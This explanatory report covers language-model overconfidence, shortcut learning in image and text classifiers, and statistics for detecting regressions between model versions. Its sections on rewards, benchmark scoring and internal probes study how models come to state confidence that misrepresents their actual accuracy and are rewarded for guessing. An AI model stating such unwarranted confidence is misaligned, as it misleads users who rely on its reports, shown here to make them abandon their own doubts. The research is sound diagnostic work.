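Three models did no better than guessing but averaged 73% to 88% confidence. Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points. GPT-5.6 Sol looked perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence in a particular match did not indicate whether that match was right. Only Claude Fable 5 had a positive correlation between confidence and correctness that was distinguishable from zero, and it was weak. A user who checked only the low-confidence matches from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 or GPT-4o would have checked the wrong ones.

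These correlations would probably look different on other tasks. All 2,019 scored matches behind them involve the same three texts, so the correlations largely reflect which text a model was surest about. Lee chose the texts because they run against stereotype, so if a model's confidence depends on how adult a text sounds, it will be high where that cue misleads. Lee presents the work as a case study and warns against reading its accuracy figures as general error rates. The study also has no human comparison, so it's unclear how hard people would find the task.

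The models' confidence also depended on how Lee asked for it. In some sessions, they had to divide 100% among the three possible writers of each text instead of choosing one. DeepSeek V4 was 88% confident when it had to name one writer. When it had to divide the percentages, it spread them about as widely as a split of 72, 19 and 9, but it was still usually wrong.

Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o's confidence was 60 points above its accuracy, while GPT-5.6 Sol's was only one point above. GPT-5.6 Sol also refused to guess in 15 sessions, in some of which it explained that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. Lee suspects that OpenAI trained for this deliberately. DeepSeek V4 is also recent, so newer models don't automatically show such progress.

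### How rewards can raise confidence

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that post-training harms calibration because it changes what the training optimises. Pretraining uses the loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, and answer A is right for 70% of them and answer B for the other 30%. If it gives A a probability of $q$, its average loss is

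$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1 - q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.7$, so the loss pushes the model towards the true frequency. Now suppose that training instead gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This keeps rising until $q = 1$. The model gets the most reward by always answering A, and its token probabilities then assign 100% to an answer that is wrong 30% of the time. Common reinforcement learning methods limit how much the model can change in one step, but many small steps in the same direction can still bring $q$ close to 1.

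The same loss, $-\ln p$, makes image classifiers overconfident once they fit all their training examples. Pretraining probably causes less overconfidence, because similar passages of text continue in different ways, and a model that is nearly certain of one continuation incurs a high loss when a different one appears.

Xie and colleagues tested five open models. They measured each model's confidence on open-ended questions by asking it whether its own answer was correct and comparing the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No". One of the models, Qwen3-4B, had already been through reinforcement learning. It answered 54% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly. Its confidence was at least 90% on about 69% of the questions and below 10% on another 25%, leaving only about 6% in between.

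They then trained three copies of this model further on the same data. The first learned to reproduce correct answers, using the same loss as pretraining. The second went through more reinforcement learning. The third learned from pairs of better and worse answers, a method called direct preference optimisation. The average ECE across seven sets of questions was 0.163 before this training. It fell to 0.034 in the copy trained on correct answers, 0.135 after more reinforcement learning and 0.117 after preference optimisation.

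These results support only part of the argument. Xie and colleagues say that the two reward-based methods made the model's confidence less reliable, but its expected calibration error (ECE) fell slightly with both. They attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence doesn't change. Preference optimisation did make the model slightly worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, while reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Because the model had already been through reinforcement learning, the experiment can't show what happens when a pretrained model first receives it. The GPT-4 charts are more direct evidence of this, though they cover only one model.

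Reward models can also raise stated confidence. Developers often train these separate networks to score replies in place of human judges. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models gave higher scores to replies that stated high confidence, regardless of the answer's quality. A language model trained to earn high scores therefore learns to state higher confidence.

None of this makes overconfidence inevitable. Xie and colleagues note that nearly all modern language models finish training with reinforcement learning, and that presumably includes the ones that did well on ConfidenceBench. The effect also depends on what developers reward. For example, in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a Brier score to the reward so that false confidence would lower the model's reward.

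### Internal signals and stated confidence

A language model's internal numbers can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied this in three families of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers that pass between layers as a network processes a text. They also had a model answer each question 50 times to measure how often it was right.

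Next, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict this accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked.

The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 (the same) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). For the accuracy probe and the confidence probe, it stayed below 0.04 in every layer. The activations can therefore shift in a way that goes with a much better chance of being right while the predicted stated confidence hardly changes.

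Miao and Ungar also tested whether changing a model's activations along such a confidence direction affects what it writes. They computed the direction by subtracting the model's average activations when it stated low confidence from those when it stated high confidence, then added multiples of it while the model was running. On mathematical problems, Mistral-7B's average stated confidence went from 23% at the most negative multiple to 99% at the most positive.

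The prompt also mattered. Miao and Ungar found an accuracy direction by the same kind of subtraction and compared it with the confidence direction. When the prompt asked only for confidence, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked the model to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. A user who asks for an answer and a confidence figure together may therefore get a less reliable figure than one who asks for them separately.

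The accuracy probe needed training on questions with known answers, so its success doesn't show that the model could produce the better estimate on its own. The models were also small by current standards. The same test on a commercial model would need access to its activations, which outside researchers usually don't have.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers trace such answers to both stages of training.

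A pretrained model makes some false statements even if its training text contains none. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a calibrated pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least about the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage that answer.

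Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs $k$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing. A model whose answer has a probability $p$ of being right can expect a score of

$$p - k(1 - p)$$

Answering is better than abstaining when this is greater than zero. That means $p > k(1 - p)$, or

$$p > \frac{k}{1 + k}$$

With $k = 0$, the threshold is zero, so any guess with the slightest chance of being right is worth making. With $k = 3$, the threshold is 3/4, and the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. (Kalai and colleagues start from the threshold $t$ and set the penalty at $t/(1 - t)$, which is the same rule. They print a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.)

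Suppose a model is certain to get 60 questions right on a 100-question test and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40. If it guesses on those 40, it will get 10 more right and 30 wrong on average.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| $k = 0$ | 70 | 60 |
| $k = 3$ | −20 | 60 |

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit but may still score "I don't know" below a reply with made-up facts. Scale AI publishes calibration errors for Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine, but ranks the models by accuracy. A developer who wants a high rank on such tests has a reason to prefer a model that guesses.

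The derivation explains why models answer when they should abstain, but not why they state high confidence. A model could guess, report 25% confidence and lose no points on a test that grades only whether the answer is right. On ConfidenceBench, many models did this with the questions that hardly anyone could answer. High stated confidence must have a further cause, such as reward models that favour it. It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from test scoring, since the derivation shows only that an incentive exists.

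### What confident errors do to users

A wrong answer does less harm if the user doubts it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, that tested whether people still decline to answer a question when an AI offers an answer. Each participant got six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some had access to advice from the language model Step 3.5 Flash.

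The researchers chose these questions because the model nearly always got them wrong, so anyone who followed its advice was not simply relying on a good source. The drop in accuracy therefore results partly from the study's design and doesn't measure the effect of AI advice in everyday use. When the researchers tried three more capable models, all three failed on one question but were often right on the other five.

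With no money at stake, participants who worked alone got 27.5% of the questions right, compared with 9.2% for those with access to the AI. The group with AI access gave more answers but fewer right ones, so the AI must have led some people away from answers they would otherwise have got right.

The table shows how often participants declined to answer. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

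| Experiment | Alone | With AI | Alone, for money | With AI, for money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| The same, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| The same, with payment reminders instead of ratings | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Recorded AI answers, always shown | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the experiment with confidence ratings, participants who worked alone and without payment rated their confidence at 29.6 out of 100 on average and got 28% of the questions right. Those with the AI rated theirs at 75.9 on average and got 10% right. Simply having an answer available made people extremely overconfident, when without it they were close to calibrated on average.

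Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. They asked for advice less often and got more answers right, but those with the AI still rarely declined to answer. The reward and penalty were equal ($k = 1$), so answering was worthwhile only with a better than even chance of being right. In the last experiment, paid participants with the AI got 14% of the questions right, declined 7% and got 79% wrong. On average, they would have lost 6.5 cents per question, compared with less than one cent for those who worked alone. Larger sums might have made them more careful.

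Capraro told IBM Think that the participants' behaviour looked like "outsourcing the judgment altogether", whereas people who get advice from another person usually shift their view only part of the way towards it. At the time of the interview, the work was a preprint that hadn't been peer reviewed. It leaves open whether people would give up their doubts as readily with an AI that is usually right. It also didn't test whether a label showing the AI's uncertainty would make people more willing to say "I don't know".

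## Which false cues do models rely on, and how do they produce confident errors?

Relying on a false cue usually gives the right answer on test cases from the same source as the training data, so researchers have to separate the cue from the answer to find out whether a model relies on it. They can change only the cue and see whether the model's output changes, remove the object the model is supposed to recognize and keep the cue, or test the model on cases where the cue and the answer no longer go together.

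### Changing only the cue

In 2020, many research groups built networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the X-rays of infected patients from one collection and all other X-rays from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), for example, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network on 408 COVID-19 X-rays from websites and figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 others from a single US hospital.

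One difference between the collections was the style of the side marker, a letter or token that shows which side of the patient is which. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and left everything else alone. They measured the effect in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and adding 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

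In the X-ray without COVID-19, the new marker raised the log-odds of the disease by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. That would be enough to take an X-ray from a 1 in 10,000 chance of COVID-19 to 99%. In the X-ray with COVID-19, the new marker lowered the log-odds by 5.63. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the log-odds for the COVID-19 X-ray as much as the marker did, and only four raised the log-odds for the other X-ray more than the marker did.

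These numbers come from one pair of X-rays, so they don't give the average effect of a marker, but other tests also suggested that the network relied on false cues. Patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the COVID-19 collection, and moving the shoulders to the top corners of an X-ray without COVID-19 raised its log-odds by 6.57. On X-rays from Valencia in Spain, the network lost half of its predictive performance. Simpler networks had the same problem, and the loss remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

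The network may also have learned some real signs of COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make X-rays from one group look like X-rays from the other. It altered the markers and the edges of the image, but it also raised or lowered the opacity of the lungs, a sign radiologists look for.

### Removing the object and keeping the cue

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), Carter, Jain and colleagues looked for the smallest part of a photograph that is enough for a network to give a confident answer. Their program starts with the whole photograph and repeatedly covers the pixels that matter least to the network's confidence, stopping before that confidence falls below a chosen level. The remaining pixels are unaltered parts of a real photograph, unlike the artificial patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved.

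A network trained on ImageNet could reach 90% confidence from, on average, 9% of a photograph's pixels. These pixels lay mostly near the borders, although the object is usually near the centre. In a photograph of a pizza, they showed mainly the shape of the plate and the table behind it, and in photographs of traffic lights and street signs, they showed sky.

The researchers kept only 5% of the pixels in small CIFAR-10 photographs. One ResNet classified 92.5% of these remnants correctly, the same as for whole photographs, and was slightly more confident on the remnants. Four people who saw remnants of this kind got 19% right, while guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. People who see whole photographs get about 94% right.

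Networks are often highly confident about images unlike any in their training data, such as photographs with 95% of their pixels covered. To test whether this explained their results, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the uncovered pixels. These networks also classified about 92.5% of new images of this kind correctly, compared with 50% for networks trained on randomly chosen pixels. The researchers conclude that the uncovered pixels contain real statistical patterns that correlate with the classes.

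This conclusion may be too strong. The program chose the pixels by their effect on the original network's answer, so the choice itself could reveal that answer to a new network. Remnants that were enough for one network were also of little use to others trained on whole photographs. One ResNet got 94.8% of its own remnants right, but a second network of the same design got only 25.8% of them right. The test shows that a few background pixels can be enough for a confident answer, but not that the network ignores the object when it is present.

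However, the networks needed fewer remaining pixels to reach a given confidence on photographs they misclassified than on those they classified correctly. One would expect the opposite from confidence alone, because the networks were less confident about the photographs they got wrong and so had less confidence to lose as pixels were removed.

MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models* suggests using the method to check how a self-driving car recognizes stop signs. If a tree branch alone can make the network detect a stop sign, the car might stop in the wrong place.

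### Testing where the correlation is broken

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was far more common in the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York (34.2%) than in those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 1.2%) or Indiana University (1.0%). The researchers trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH together, then tested it on new X-rays.

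They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

| Test X-rays | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

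The network did much better on the two hospitals together than on either one alone. In the combined test, most X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and most without it came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital helped a great deal. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking the X-rays by hospital alone would give an AUC of 0.861. Recognising the hospital was also easy, as a separate network did so correctly for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, partly from the metal side markers that technicians place on the patient.

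The score of 0.931 therefore greatly overstated the network's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones at the same hospital. The drop to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that the network was worse at finding pneumonia there, since its score was about the same as within Mount Sinai and higher than within the NIH.

A second experiment tested whether the hospital cue could also do harm. Each set of patients had 20,000 people, half from each hospital, and 5% overall had pneumonia. The researchers varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

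| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the higher the network scored on X-rays from its two training hospitals and the lower it scored on those from Indiana. A developer who saw only the scores from the training hospitals would have picked the network with 0.899, the highest value in the second-to-last column, but that network had the lowest score in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The gap between the two columns is well established for the unequal sets, but the size of the decline in Indiana is not.

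### How reliance grows with the strength of the correlation

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) controlled the strength of the false cue. In one experiment, they trained a network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with the patient's sex as the false cue. They selected the training X-rays so that 95% showed either a man with the condition or a woman without it. They tested the network on the usual test set, on one where sex and diagnosis were unrelated, and on one where the training pattern was reversed. They did the same with retinal scans and handwritten digits. The table gives the AUC for ordinary training.

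| Task | False cue | Usual test set | Cue unrelated | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs | Patient's sex | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Deposits under the retina | Artificial image distortion | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | Thickness of the writing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

When the cue was reversed, the chest X-ray network did slightly worse than chance. This would have been hard to predict from its results on the other two test sets. The networks also had to learn to predict the false cue itself, which may have made them more likely than an ordinary classifier to use it.

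Müller and Berens also varied the correlation up to 98%. They measured reliance on the cue indirectly, by how much various remedies improved the AUC when the cue was reversed. For the digits, the remedies made no substantial difference at correlations of 85% or lower. Most raised the AUC by about 0.05 to 0.10 at 95%, and the best raised it by 0.25 to 0.30 at 98%. For the retinal scans, the gains at 98% reached 0.40 to 0.50. For the chest X-rays, several remedies helped even at correlations between 70% and 85%, so there is no single level below which a correlation is harmless. The measure is rough because a remedy that doesn't work produces no gain even if the model relies on the cue.

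### False cues in language

Language models can rely on the form of a text instead of its meaning. In textual inference, a model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences share most of their words, one often follows from the other, but "the cat chased the dog" doesn't follow from "the dog chased the cat". *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists this word overlap among the cues that can mislead large language models.

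The survey by Song and colleagues covers models that learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. These examples can contain false cues too. If every example that mentions a city expresses a negative opinion, the model may label a new sentence as negative because it mentions a city. Song and colleagues report that larger models also have this problem and that several studies found them more prone to it, possibly because they are better at picking up patterns from examples, including misleading ones.

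*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied a less obvious cue, the grammatical structure of a sentence. It builds on a 2019 finding by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen that language models often used rules of thumb about sentence structure to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Shaib and colleagues trained OLMo-2, an open language model, on 21,606 examples that linked pairs such as a city and its country or an artist and a genre. Each kind of fact had its own sentence structure. In one sentence used for countries, the first item "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the second. The sentences for the other kinds of fact were equally vague about the link but arranged the parts of speech differently.

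They then asked the model to complete the pairs in new sentences. The table shows how often its largest version, with 13 billion parameters, answered correctly.

| Wording | Usual structure for this kind of fact | Structure from another kind of fact |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |

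Changing a sentence's structure cut accuracy by more than half, even though the meaning stayed much the same. Antonyms changed the meaning but hardly affected the answers as long as the structure stayed the same. The two smaller versions of the model showed the same pattern. But structure alone was not enough, as the model usually failed when random words filled the familiar structure. The paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", is therefore not typical of these results.

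Shaib and colleagues deliberately created this correlation, so they also tested models that had not trained on their examples. The models judged the sentiment of short texts, and the researchers counted a structure as familiar if the model had answered correctly with the original wording and as unfamiliar if it had not. On prompts reworded with synonyms, OLMo-2's accuracy was 85% for familiar structures and 48% for unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o's was 69% and 36%, and Llama 4 Maverick showed no difference. This evidence is weaker because a model that fails on one wording will probably fail on a close variant, so some difference would appear even without any shortcut. Shaib and colleagues also call the GPT-4o and Llama results speculative, since nobody outside the companies can confirm what those models trained on.

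They also didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lee's 2026 case study with the three exam answers included several newer models, some of which were confidently wrong about who had written what. But Lee didn't give the models the same content in different styles, so the study can't establish that style caused these errors.

### How a calibrated model becomes confidently wrong

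False cues can combine to produce a confident error. For example, a simple classifier might choose between two equally common classes using three cues, each of which points to one class or the other. In the training data, the true cue is right 73% of the time, false cue A 82% and false cue B 95%. The cues are independent given the class, so within each class, an error by one doesn't make an error by another more or less likely.

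A cue that is right with probability $r$ multiplies the odds of the class it points to by $r/(1-r)$. In log-odds, it therefore adds a weight of

$$w = \ln \frac{r}{1 - r}$$

This gives weights of 1 for the true cue, 1.5 for A and 3 for B (the percentages above are rounded). For each class, the classifier adds the weights of the cues that point to it and subtracts the weights of the cues that point away. These weights are exactly right for the training data, so the classifier's confidence is perfectly calibrated there.

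The table covers the cases in which the true cue is right. A positive total means that the classifier chooses the right class.

| Cue A | Cue B | Log-odds of the right class | Answer | Confidence in the answer | Share of these cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5 | right | 99.6% | 77.9% |
| misleads | right | 1 − 1.5 + 3 = 2.5 | right | 92% | 17.4% |
| right | misleads | 1 + 1.5 − 3 = −0.5 | wrong | 62% | 3.9% |
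| misleads | misleads | 1 − 1.5 − 3 = −3.5 | wrong | 97% | 0.9% |

In the bottom row, the classifier is 97% confident and wrong, although the true cue points to the right answer. This is consistent with its calibration. In about 2,160 out of 10,000 training cases, A and B agree with each other and disagree with the true cue. The classifier follows A and B every time, which is right in about 2,100 of these cases and wrong in about 60, and nothing in the three cues distinguishes the two groups.

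The weight of B is greater than the other two weights combined, so the classifier's answer always follows B. The true cue can raise or lower the classifier's confidence but never changes the answer. The classifier is 95% accurate on the training data, the same as if it used B alone.

Now suppose someone uses the classifier in a new place where A and B have nothing to do with the class, so each is right half the time. Its accuracy drops to 50%, but its average confidence is still 88%. When A and B both contradict the true cue, the classifier is still 97% confident but is now right only 27% of the time. The true cue alone would still be right in 73% of all cases.

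The formula for the weights also suggests why reliance on a cue can rise so steeply when the correlation is already strong. Raising the correlation from 95% to 98% adds about as much weight as raising it from 88% to 95%. Real networks are more complicated than this classifier, since their cues overlap and their training often makes them overconfident. A network that was already overconfident on its training source would be even more confident in these wrong answers.

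### When a correlated cue is legitimate evidence

The classifier's use of A and B may be reasonable, since they raise its accuracy from 73% to 95% on cases like its training data. A doctor would also consider pneumonia more likely in a hospital where a third of the X-rays show it than in one where one in a hundred do. Carter and colleagues accept that the pixel patterns they found are valid within the photo collections. If a correlation holds wherever people use the model, removing the cue will mostly create errors.

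This defence fails when the correlation doesn't hold in use, and developers can't always tell in advance where that will happen. The correlation can change even within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues learned only later that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common in the ward X-rays (41% compared with 33%), so a model could use the type of scanner as a cue for pneumonia. If the hospital moved the scanners around, that cue would become misleading.

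Some cues correlate with the right answer everywhere but are useless for the task. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a network can learn to find the tube instead of the collapse. It would do well on X-rays from any hospital that treats the condition this way. But Zech and colleagues point out that it might miss new emergency patients, who don't have a tube yet and are the ones who need the diagnosis. Carter and colleagues mention a similar case, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the rulers dermatologists place next to spots they already suspect.

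A cue can also mislead the person who reads the model's output. Suppose a doctor knows that pneumonia is common on a ward and treats the model's high score for an X-ray as independent evidence of the disease. If the score is high partly because the model recognised the ward's scanner, the doctor has counted the ward's high rate of pneumonia twice.

Even when the cue improves average accuracy, the errors it causes are concentrated in particular groups. In Müller and Berens's training data, few women had fluid around their lungs, so a network that relies on sex will tend to miss the condition in women. A hospital whose patients matched the training data would see a good overall score and might never notice these missed cases.

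Testing at another hospital doesn't always expose such a cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals as well as the original ones. If more men than women have the disease at both places, a network that uses sex will keep some of its accuracy at the new hospital without detecting any sign of the disease. To discover this, testers need cases in which sex is no longer correlated with the diagnosis, so they must first suspect that the network is using it.

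## How can a regression be measured and told apart from chance?

When developers discover that a model relies on a false cue, they usually retrain or replace the model. To find out whether the new version makes new errors, they need to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one. Each case then falls into one of four groups.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
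| Old version right | still right | negative flip |
| Old version wrong | positive flip | still wrong |

The old version's accuracy is the share of cases in the top row, and the new version's accuracy is the share in the first column. Both include the cases that are still right, so these cancel out when we subtract one accuracy from the other:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = \text{positive flip rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

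Suppose accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. The formula shows only that the positive flip rate is two percentage points higher than the negative flip rate (NFR). The NFR itself could be anywhere from 0% to 18%. It can't be higher because the new version gets only 18% of cases wrong, and every negative flip is one of those errors.

| | Still right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
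| No negative flips | 80% | 0% | 2% | 18% |
| Independent errors | 65.6% | 14.4% | 16.4% | 3.6% |
| As many negative flips as possible | 62% | 18% | 20% | 0% |

In the middle row, the two versions' results on a case are independent, so the new version fails on 18% of the cases that used to work, or 14.4% of all cases (18% of 80%).

Two versions trained on similar data usually fail on many of the same cases, so their NFR is lower than it would be if their errors were independent. *Positive-Congruent Training* therefore divides the measured NFR by the NFR that independent errors would produce, and calls the result the relative NFR. Two separately trained copies of one ImageNet classifier had an NFR of 6.4%. Independent errors would have given 21.1%, so the relative NFR was 30%. At that ratio, the example above would have an NFR of about 4.4%.

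Many answers can flip between right and wrong even if accuracy doesn't change. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined public test results for compressed models, for instance ones whose parameters had been stored less precisely. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of these 145, more than 7% of the answers had flipped. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. The McNemar test, a standard check of whether one kind of flip outnumbers the other, rightly finds no difference there, because it isn't designed to detect flips that balance out.

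### Different denominators

Researchers divide the number of negative flips by different totals, and sometimes give the resulting rates the same name. The last column of the table below uses the example with independent errors.

| Measure | Negative flips as a share of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NFR | all cases | 14.4% |
| Conditional NFR | cases the old version got right | 18% |
| Negative flip impact | cases the new version gets wrong | 80% |

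*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) uses "NFR" for the second measure. The third comes from *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022). *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (2020) subtracts the last two measures from 100%, so that higher scores are better. In the example, the resulting "backward trust compatibility" would be 82% and the "backward error compatibility" 20%.

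A low negative flip rate (NFR) can be misleading if the new version is very accurate. A version that gets 99.5% of cases right has an NFR of at most 0.5%, even if all its errors are new. Its negative flip impact, the share of its errors that are new, would then be 100%. If a company's other software has been adapted to catch the old version's errors, it may miss the new ones.

Gains and losses with different denominators can't be subtracted from each other. *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral* (2026) studied how language models answer questions from shortened documents instead of the full text. On one set of questions, shortening corrected the answer in 19.1% of all cases and spoiled 35.7% of the answers that had been right. Accuracy therefore rose if fewer than 53.5% of the answers were right to begin with, even though subtracting the two percentages would suggest a fall of 16.6 points.

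### Flips that happen by chance

Some flips come from randomness in training. Cai and colleagues trained a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, then retrained it with a different random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. The NFR was 3.67%, meaning that in 3.67% of the test sentences, the first parser's analysis was perfect and the second parser's was not. When they replaced the parser with one of a different design, the NFR was 3.84%. Retraining the old design caused almost as many flips as switching to the new one, so the second figure alone doesn't show how many flips were due to the new design.

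Language models add a second kind of randomness. They usually pick each token partly at random, so they can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares this to flaky tests in ordinary software, which pass on one run and fail on another without any change to the program.

If the old version answers a question correctly with probability $p_{\text{old}}$ and the new one with probability $p_{\text{new}}$, a comparison of one answer from each shows a negative flip with probability

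$$p_{\text{old}} \, (1 - p_{\text{new}})$$

If both versions get a question right half the time, a quarter of comparisons will show a negative flip, where the old version is right and the new one is wrong. Another quarter will show a positive flip, although the chance of a right answer hasn't changed. If 30% of the questions in a test are like this and the rest always produce the same result, comparing a model with itself would give a negative flip rate (NFR) of about 7.5%.

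Comparing single answers can also miss real changes. If the chance of a right answer falls from 90% to 50%, a single comparison shows a negative flip 45% of the time, no change 50% of the time and a positive flip 5% of the time.

The choice of questions can make chance flips look like a regression. A company might build its test from questions that the old version answered correctly on one attempt. Some of those answers were lucky, so even an identical model would get some of the questions wrong. No gains can offset these losses, because the test contains no questions that the old version got wrong.

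Researchers often set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero, so that it picks the most probable token at every step. Sheng and Lu did this to make their results repeatable. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls lowering the temperature a brittle solution that works only on the exact same model. Some models, including the three from OpenAI that Xu and Wu tested, don't offer the setting.

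### Asking each question many times

Xu and Wu instead measured how often each version gets each question right. They asked each of the three models 900 questions, 50 times each, which produced 135,000 answers. They changed only the model name in the request between versions.

They then applied Fisher's exact test to the numbers of right and wrong answers for each question. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two versions were equally good at that question. If the old version is right 45 times out of 50 and the new one 35 times, the p-value is 0.023. If the new one is right only 25 times, the p-value is below 0.0001.

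Researchers often treat a p-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real difference. With 500 questions, however, up to about 25 could fall below that limit by chance even if none had changed. Xu and Wu therefore controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the changes they reported, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of all $m$ tests from smallest to largest and gives the $k$-th smallest its own limit:

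$$0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

The procedure finds the largest p-value within its limit, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applied it to 166 tests. The 77th smallest p-value was 0.0228, just under its limit of 0.0232, and no larger p-value was within its limit, so 77 results passed. On average, at most about four of those 77 would be false alarms, but the procedure can't identify which ones.

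The question whose right answers fell from 45 to 35 would not have passed in Xu and Wu's study. Its p-value of 0.023 would pass only if at least about 46% of the questions in the comparison passed, and in their data no more than 26% ever did.

They also required the share of right answers to change by at least 20 percentage points, because even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough attempts. They classified a question as practically unchanged only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 20 points of zero. Questions that met neither standard counted as inconclusive.

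Finally, they used a permutation baseline to measure how many changes the procedure would report if the two versions were identical. For each question, they pooled the 100 answers from the two versions, divided them at random into two groups of 50 and ran the procedure again. They did this 1,000 times for each pair of versions on each of three tests. In at least 95% of these runs, the procedure reported no changes, so sampling noise can hardly explain the regressions between the real versions.

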